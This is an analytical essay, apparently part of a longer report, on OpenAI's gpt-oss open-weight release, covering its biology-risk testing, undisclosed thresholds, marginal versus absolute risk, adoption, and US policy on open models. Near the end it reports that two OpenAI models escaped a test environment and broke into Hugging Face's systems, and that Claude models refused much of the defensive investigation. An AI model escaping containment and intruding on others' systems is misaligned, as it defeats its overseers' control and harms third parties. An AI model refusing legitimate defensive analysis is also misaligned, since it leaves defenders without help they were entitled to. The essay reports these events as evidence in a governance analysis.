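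The count of three out of four depends on which human score is the standard. If a model had to beat the higher score on each test, o3 would have passed only two. If the lower score was enough, o3 would have passed all four with the ProtocolQA score that OpenAI reported in April 2025. That score was 43%, one point above the median expert, for a version of o3 that did not refuse requests and could search the web. In July, OpenAI reported a lower score for that version, after doing more to stop models from finding answers online.

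The correction was reasonable, because looking up the answers does not demonstrate an ability to fix a failing experiment. But it lowered o3's score from just above one of the two expert scores to below both. Without knowing the thresholds, outsiders cannot tell whether such a change would affect a model's classification.

One reviewer urgently recommended leaving ProtocolQA out of the thresholds because it only imperfectly covers the troubleshooting an attacker would need. OpenAI kept it as a "required component" of the assessment, writing that it provided a unique signal and that removing it would leave "a major gap". Keeping a difficult test of practical skill can be read as caution, but ProtocolQA was also the one standard test on which gpt-oss was clearly below the experts. Without it or a replacement, the remaining results would have looked much more like High capability.

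OpenAI told METR that it decided on High through "a holistic process" that took into account test results, likely attacks, available safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not reveal the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

Registering a threshold in advance stops a company from choosing it to fit the result. For example, a model that scores 40% on a test would fail if the limit were 38% but pass if it were 42%. Someone who sees only the score and a statement that it was below the limit has to trust that the company set the limit first. METR suggested that developers publish fixed thresholds or at least share updates with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation that uses them. Even the second option would have let METR confirm OpenAI's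 account without giving the public a detailed guide to OpenAI's most sensitive tests.

In the model card, OpenAI disclosed one indicative threshold, the strong expert's score of 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench. But it created this test for the gpt-oss paper, so the threshold cannot have been in place for long.

A preset threshold also guarantees less because the framework lets the Safety Advisory Group look beyond the scores, which can make a decision stricter or more lenient. In its announcement of the new version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework (2025)*, OpenAI promised "clearer operational guidance" on how it evaluates models. The framework explains the order of steps clearly enough, but an outsider with every published score for gpt-oss still could not work out its classification.

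### How far below High o3 was

OpenAI partly avoided the problem of hidden thresholds by comparing gpt-oss with o3. If o3 is below High and gpt-oss is no more capable, gpt-oss must also be below High, wherever the threshold is. This argument depends on o3 being classified correctly. It is also weaker where gpt-oss matched o3, as it did on average across SecureBio's four tests.

In the system card for o3, a safety report published in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It expected its models to cross the High threshold "in the near future". A model that performs about as well as o3 may therefore be only slightly below that threshold.

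On 17 July, 19 days before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use software to complete tasks for a user. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that this was the first launch OpenAI had treated as High in biology. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, but was taking a precautionary approach.

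The agent also scored below the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA, although it scored higher than any other model OpenAI tested. OpenAI therefore did not treat the median expert's score as a minimum for High. The ProtocolQA result could support the case that gpt-oss was below High, but could not prove it.

SecureBio's tests gave good reasons to rate the agent above o3. SecureBio gave it ten very difficult biology questions that depended on thorough literature searches. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. SecureBio also found that the agent could combine background knowledge, experimental design and practical advice in one piece of work better than earlier models. It had judged the altered gpt-oss less reliable than o3, so these findings also put gpt-oss below the agent.

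Still, OpenAI described the agent's advance over its earlier models as "incremental". Testing the altered gpt-oss directly against the agent in biology would have been useful, because it would have shown how far the altered model was from one that OpenAI treated as High. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that the agent's classification made testing gpt-oss in biology "especially important", but they kept o3 as their closed model for comparison.

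OpenAI could treat the agent as High and still launch it, with extra work to monitor and restrict it, whereas treating gpt-oss as High would have ended the planned release. The case for precaution was stronger for gpt-oss because OpenAI could never withdraw it once released, but OpenAI also had a stronger incentive to find that it fell below the High threshold. That incentive does not prove that OpenAI skewed the classification, since gpt-oss did score lower, but it explains why METR wanted thresholds that other people could inspect.

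Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, and also treated it as High in biology. In August 2025, OpenAI was at least consistent in keeping the models it treated as High on its own servers, behind additional safeguards, and publishing weights only for models it placed below that level.

### When small steps add up

The finding that gpt-oss did not significantly advance open models is an argument from marginal risk, and the same argument could justify a long series of releases that together add much more danger. Suppose the best open model scores 20% on a biology test and strong experts score 45%. Ten developers then each release a model that scores 3 points more than the last, and each considers a lead of less than 5 points too small to matter. The tenth model scores 50%, which is higher than the experts.

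| Release | Score | Lead over the previous best | Lead over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 3 points | 3 points |
| 5 | 35% | 3 points | 15 points |
| 8 | 44% | 3 points | 24 points |
| 9 | 47% | 3 points | 27 points |
| 10 | 50% | 3 points | 30 points |

Each developer can truthfully call its own improvement small, but the ninth model scores higher than the experts, and the tenth scores 30 points higher than the model the series began with. If the test has a margin of error of 4 points, each developer can report that its model is "within noise" of the previous best, although a 30-point rise is far too large to be noise.

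A fixed limit prevents this. If nobody may publish a model that scores above 45%, the eighth release goes ahead and the ninth does not. OpenAI applied a fixed limit to gpt-oss by asking whether it reached High, and the framework's 2021 baseline should keep that limit from shifting as later models are released. But a developer can change a private limit without anyone outside noticing. If it raised the limit in the example to 48% after testing the ninth model, the public would learn only that the model had passed.

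Wallace and colleagues called for attention to absolute risk with such a series in mind. They warned that it could push the best open models to High or beyond "even without any clear step change". OpenAI had reasoned similarly about its own products in the ChatGPT agent system card, where it wrote that each recent gain might look minor in isolation but that together such gains could take a model across the High threshold.

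That reasoning does not make gpt-oss High, because it was somewhat less capable than o3. However, gpt-oss was a small advance among open models, and Wallace and colleagues accepted that it might slightly increase what those models could do in biology. The next developer could then compare its own model with gpt-oss.

A defender of marginal risk could answer that withholding one model achieves little. If the fifth developer in the example keeps its model private and another developer publishes an equal one a month later, the world gains only a month. That is a fair point if other developers would act the same way regardless, but releases influence each other. DeepSeek's R1 helped bring about gpt-oss, and gpt-oss could in turn encourage others to publish. If all ten developers use the argument, they still produce the 30 points together, even though each is right about its own small step.

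Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had for earlier releases because the company could do little about the model once it was public. That is also a reason to give absolute risk more weight. In the framework, OpenAI treats any one round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, and plans to reassess models as testing methods improve. OpenAI could restrict a model on its own servers if a reassessment showed it was more dangerous than expected, but it could only issue a warning about gpt-oss.

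The framework also says OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI did not need this exception for gpt-oss, which it had placed below High. The exception would be hard to use for a later open model, because so few safeguards remain once weights are published that OpenAI could seldom claim to be more protective than its rival.

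### Whether the tests could have stopped gpt-oss

Under the framework, the test results could have stopped the release. If the altered model had clearly outscored the experts on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, the Safety Advisory Group would have had little basis for concluding that it was below the High threshold. The chief executive could still have overruled the group, but only by breaking a published commitment, and the board could have reversed his decision.

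By July 2025, gpt-oss was unlikely to reach High because OpenAI had aimed for roughly the ability of its smaller reasoning models. The Safety Advisory Group had already placed both o3 and o4-mini below High in April. OpenAI had also tried malicious fine-tuning on o4-mini before it finished the gpt-oss experiments, so it had a good idea of what the method could achieve. The choice of how capable to make gpt-oss probably did more to keep it below High than anything in the final review. Making that choice early is sensible for a model whose release cannot be undone, though in biology it left less room for error than the comparison with o3 suggests.

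The tests could delay gpt-oss, and Altman gave them as the reason for the July postponement. But the limit of 14 business days ruled out any advice that would have required a long delay. Under the framework, for example, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for laboratory studies of whether a model helps novices with real experiments. Such a study would probably have taken far longer than 14 business days, so METR could not have recommended one within its instructions.

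According to the model card, OpenAI responded to the reviewers by adding training data for the attack, adding or correcting evaluations, and making its reporting clearer. None of these changes altered the released model, its licence or who could download it. METR suggested one measure to reduce the risk but rated it low priority, and OpenAI did not adopt it.

Zvi wrote that OpenAI had "caved under various pressures" in releasing open weights. The test results are consistent with that claim, because a company under pressure to publish would also want to know whether it could do so safely. Still, OpenAI had classified ChatGPT agent as High on incomplete evidence less than three weeks earlier, which is some reason to think it would not have released gpt-oss regardless of the results. But that classification had only led OpenAI to add safeguards to a product it launched anyway. If OpenAI had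 classified gpt-oss as High, it would have had to choose for the first time between following its framework and going ahead with a release it had promised in public.

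## What followed the release of gpt-oss, and whether OpenAI kept opening models

Many developers adopted gpt-oss, but Chinese companies came to dominate open models in the months after its release. Over the following year, OpenAI published two more notable sets of open weights, both for narrow tasks. By early November 2026, OpenAI had apparently not announced a more capable successor to gpt-oss.

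### Who downloaded gpt-oss

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) followed about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, until March 2026. It found that developers had adopted gpt-oss more widely than models from longer-established companies such as the French developer Mistral. It also compared each model's Hugging Face downloads with a target for models of its size. gpt-oss-120b and a model from Nvidia reached roughly 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short of its target.

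OpenAI had also presented gpt-oss as a way to get other countries to build on American technology, but it was less successful at this. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, days before the release. Their lead then grew from 23 million downloads to 428 million by March 2026. One reason was that models with fewer than 10 billion weights accounted for about three-quarters of downloads, and gpt-oss did not come in a version that small. In February 2026, six small versions of Alibaba's Qwen drew 32.9 million downloads, about as many as the models of OpenAI and five other developers combined.

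Download counts are a crude measure of use. An automated test may download the same file repeatedly, while a bank that runs a model for 10,000 employees may download it only once. Lambert and Brand therefore also counted altered versions uploaded with a label naming the original model. By February 2026, 69% of new altered versions were based on Qwen models. They named Meta, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek as the main sources of the rest, along with many smaller laboratories, but not OpenAI. Developers therefore probably used gpt-oss unaltered more often than they built on it. The lack of base models may have discouraged them from building on it.

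Independent developers' share of all downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026). Many of these developers compress or adapt a company's model and share the result, so someone looking for gpt-oss may download a version that OpenAI has never seen.

OpenAI hoped that companies would run gpt-oss for some work and pay for OpenAI's API for the rest. In a survey reported in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 50% of developers used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% used only closed ones. These figures do not show how many gpt-oss users became OpenAI customers.

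OpenAI also used gpt-oss-120b in some speed tests of its own chip. It published the results in August 2026 in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. Makers of other chips can download the same model and compare their results, which they could not do if OpenAI had tested only on GPT-5.6.

### What silence about misuse can show

At the launch, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new flaws in gpt-oss-20b. It was mainly interested in ways the model might misbehave on its own, such as by deceiving its user or deliberately doing badly on a test. Knowing about such flaws helps companies run the released model safely, but it is less useful for predicting what attackers will do, because they can retrain the model to behave as they like.

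The best-known malicious program built on gpt-oss was a research prototype. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, ransomware that used gpt-oss-20b to write its attack scripts. Researchers at New York University then identified the program as their own. ESET had found it because the researchers had uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a public service that scans files for malware. If criminals had written the same program and kept it off such services, OpenAI would have had no record that its model was involved.

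Suppose fraudsters use a model to write 50,000 letters to pensioners. If they use OpenAI's API, the company may spot the pattern and close their account. If they run gpt-oss on their own computer, the pensioners are the first outsiders to see the letters. Some will call the police, but the police cannot reliably tell from a letter whether a model wrote it, or which one.

| What OpenAI might want to know or do | Model on its servers | Downloaded gpt-oss |
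|---|---|---|
| Notice an unusual volume of requests | Yes, for each account | No |
| Read suspicious requests | Yes | No |
| Learn that someone has retrained the model | Yes, because the training runs on its servers | Only if someone publishes or reports it |
| Stop an abuser | It can close the account | It can only ask others to act |

The lack of reported misuse is even weaker evidence that gpt-oss is not being misused than it was for GPT-2. In 2019 amateurs often asked for help in public, where OpenAI could read the request, but by 2025 they could download an altered model. If outsiders would learn of only one case of misuse in twenty, finding none would lower the estimated probability of misuse only from 50% to about 49%.

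The absence of a catastrophe is easier to observe, since nobody would overlook an attack that killed thousands of people. But such attacks were extremely rare before gpt-oss. If the model had doubled a yearly risk of one in a thousand, the chance of a first year without such an attack would still have been 99.8%.

OpenAI and other companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter against restricting open models. The signatories concede that, once a developer has released a model's weights, altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

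Models kept on a developer's servers can still cause harm. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face asked Anthropic's Claude models to help investigate, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. According to Brookings, the company then turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which gave it useful information. The episode is a good argument for giving defenders open models, but a weaker one for the claim that open weights are safer. OpenAI was running the escaped models and could shut them down, which it could not do with a stranger's copy of gpt-oss.

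### The open models that came next

In October 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that help websites decide which messages to remove. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reported that they are fine-tuned versions of the two gpt-oss models, released under the same Apache 2.0 licence. OpenAI developed them with the chat service Discord, the company SafetyKit and ROOST, an organisation that promotes open tools for online safety.

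A website's moderators give gpt-oss-safeguard a written policy, such as a ban on selling game accounts, and a user's message. The model reasons about whether the message breaks the policy and returns a verdict. Moderators can change the policy without retraining the model, as they would have to do with a conventional classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. They can also read the model's reasoning to see why it flagged a message, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases gpt-oss-safeguard open source models for flexible AI safety*. To encourage people to use the models, ROOST set up a community for practitioners and planned a hackathon with OpenAI and Hugging Face in San Francisco that December.

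Publishing gpt-oss-safeguard added little risk, because anyone could already download gpt-oss and fine-tune it. A spammer could use the new model to practise getting past moderators, as OpenAI had conceded about its GPT-2 detector, but would have to guess the website's policy. The release is also weak evidence of how much capability OpenAI was prepared to publish, because OpenAI had adapted an existing open model for a job that customers wanted done.

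The Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is even narrower. This small open-weight model finds personal information in text so that software can remove it. According to The Decoder, it reads a document once and labels sensitive parts, such as passwords, but does not generate text. A hospital could run it on its own computers to remove names from a patient's record before sending the text to a paid API. OpenAI described the filter as part of an effort to give developers practical tools for using AI safely.

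These releases resemble CLIP and Whisper, which OpenAI published while withholding its main language models. OpenAI could have published the Privacy Filter under its 2022 policy without anyone calling the release a reversal.

A new general-purpose open model would be better evidence of a lasting change, and OpenAI does not seem to have published one. On its Hugging Face page of open models, OpenAI still called gpt-oss-120b its "most advanced" in April 2026. The release list on OpenAI's website has nine entries from 9 July to 4 November 2026. They include GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and several cheaper GPT-6 models, but no open-weight language model.

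### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers often measure the gap between open and closed models by how many months an open model takes to match what a closed one could already do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average at about four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Mozilla reported that the gap on 1 September 2026 was 5 points. The UK AI Security Institute has estimated a lag of four to seven months for cybersecurity tasks.

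Mozilla made its own estimate, using what it described as a simplified calculation, from METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla found that open models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months. The length of task that closed models could manage was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models could. When the best closed model managed a 12-hour task, the best open model would have managed one of about 7 hours.

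Kimi K3, an open model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how an average can hide large differences between tasks. It scored 88.3 on a test of working through typed commands, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On professional knowledge work it was 92 Elo points behind Anthropic's Fable 5, which means that judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. The models' developers ran most of the tests in Mozilla's comparison, so small differences deserve little weight.

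Wallace and colleagues predicted in their gpt-oss paper that even small open models might eventually reach High capability. Large open models had probably come close to that level by 2026. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent. If the average four-month lag applied, open models reached a similar level of general ability before the end of that year, and Kimi K3 arrived more than seven months after that.

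However, these indexes measure general ability, which is only a rough guide to whether a novice could get meaningful help with a biological weapon, and OpenAI classified the agent as High only as a precaution. The right test would be to put the newest open models through the same malicious fine-tuning as gpt-oss.

The prediction is less certain for small models. Mozilla reported that the best model able to run on a single graphics processor, as gpt-oss-120b can, scored 23 points below the leader on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best model able to run on a single server scored 10 points below the leader. But OpenAI's baseline for High is fixed, so a small model can reach High while still scoring below the leader. It only has to match what much larger models could do in biology in about 2025.

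### What the 2025 rule would mean for Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which is above High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received this classification.

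OpenAI required gpt-oss to stay below High capability even after malicious fine-tuning. The same rule excludes an open version of Astra, the company's best product.

The rule matters more for OpenAI's cheaper models, because gpt-oss-120b had come close to one of those, o4-mini. Four weeks after announcing Astra's classification, OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as having "near-Astra intelligence" for coding and other professional work at a fifth of Astra's price. If OpenAI again released an open model close to one of its cheap commercial models, as it did in 2025, that model might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. To stay below High, the open model would have to be much further behind OpenAI's paid products than gpt-oss-120b was, and developers could then download Kimi K3 instead.

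OpenAI had found both the absolute and the marginal risk of gpt-oss acceptable. A new OpenAI model as capable as Kimi K3 would add little marginal risk, since people can already download Kimi K3, but it might reach the High level in OpenAI's framework. The framework would then block the release unless the company used its exception for cases where a competitor has released such a model first.

Withholding Astra also gives only a temporary delay if open models keep catching up. If the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months holds, an open model with Astra's cyber abilities would appear between January and April 2027. The estimate comes from earlier, less capable models, so the delay could be longer. Software companies could use that time to find and fix flaws before everyone has a tool for exploiting them. Howard described the same "breathing room" for GPT-2, but it probably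 matters more for a model that can break into computers than for one that writes fake news.

### OpenAI and the proposed restrictions on open models

Kimi K3 came so close to the best American models that the Trump administration considered acting against its developer and others like it. Officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* relayed these details from the New York Times, which also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had cited national security in pushing for restrictions on their Chinese rivals.

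Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described OpenAI as warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open models. OpenAI's public position was softer. A spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework. OpenAI did not explain how open models would fit into one.

Microsoft and other companies published their letter on 24 July. OpenAI was not among the original signatories but joined an expanded list, according to Fortune (2026), while Anthropic did not sign. The signatories urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defended distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another, as a normal technique, but accepted that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

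A company could sign this letter and still want action against competitors it accuses of copying. But if the New York Times was right about the lobbying, OpenAI was privately asking for restrictions that would have removed some of the strongest open models from the American market. The newspaper relied on current and former government and industry officials, and it is suing OpenAI over copyright, as The Decoder noted. Even without the newspaper's report, OpenAI's public statements show that it was defending open models in principle while leaving itself room to support limits on powerful ones.

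OpenAI's concern about distillation also gives it a reason not to publish a stronger model. OpenAI said the process it used to train gpt-oss to reason was similar to the one for o4-mini. Anyone with the weights can generate millions of worked answers and use them to train a competing model, and OpenAI cannot stop them by closing an account. A stronger open model would give competitors more useful answers to train on.

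The administration chose not to restrict open models for the time being. On 4 August its officials told American companies that a new programme of voluntary safety reviews before release would not cover open models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reported that only the most powerful closed models would go through the reviews. The programme therefore applies to OpenAI's main products but, as it stands, would not cover a new gpt-oss model.

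That is odd for safety, because a review before release is most valuable for a model that nobody can withdraw afterwards. In *Keeping America out in front on AI*, OpenAI had asked for a formal government process to evaluate the most advanced systems, but it did not mention open weights. A decision to publish a stronger open model would still depend on OpenAI's own tests and thresholds, as it did in 2025.

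### A limited change of policy

OpenAI partly changed its approach to releases in August 2025, when it published a general-purpose language model close to a product it was selling. It has continued to build on gpt-oss, and it publicly opposed restrictions on open models, while Anthropic initially stayed silent.

A company with a settled policy of publishing language models normally keeps publishing new ones. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, Qwen 3 in April 2025 and Qwen 3.5 in February 2026. OpenAI published one generation, gpt-oss, then moved from GPT-5 to GPT-6 without releasing an open successor. One could still come, since only fifteen months have passed and OpenAI took almost six years to follow GPT-2, but in those fifteen months it fell far behind the companies it had hoped to compete with.

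On this record, OpenAI's August 2025 release was limited to models that were behind the frontier and below its High danger threshold, and such releases have not yet become a regular practice. Keeping open models below High leaves OpenAI less room each year, because the threshold stays fixed while developers expect more from an open model. The Privacy Filter and gpt-oss-safeguard avoid this problem because their users need them to do only one job well. A general-purpose successor would have to be good enough to compete with Kimi K3 and still remain below High after OpenAI had tested it by trying to make it as dangerous as possible.
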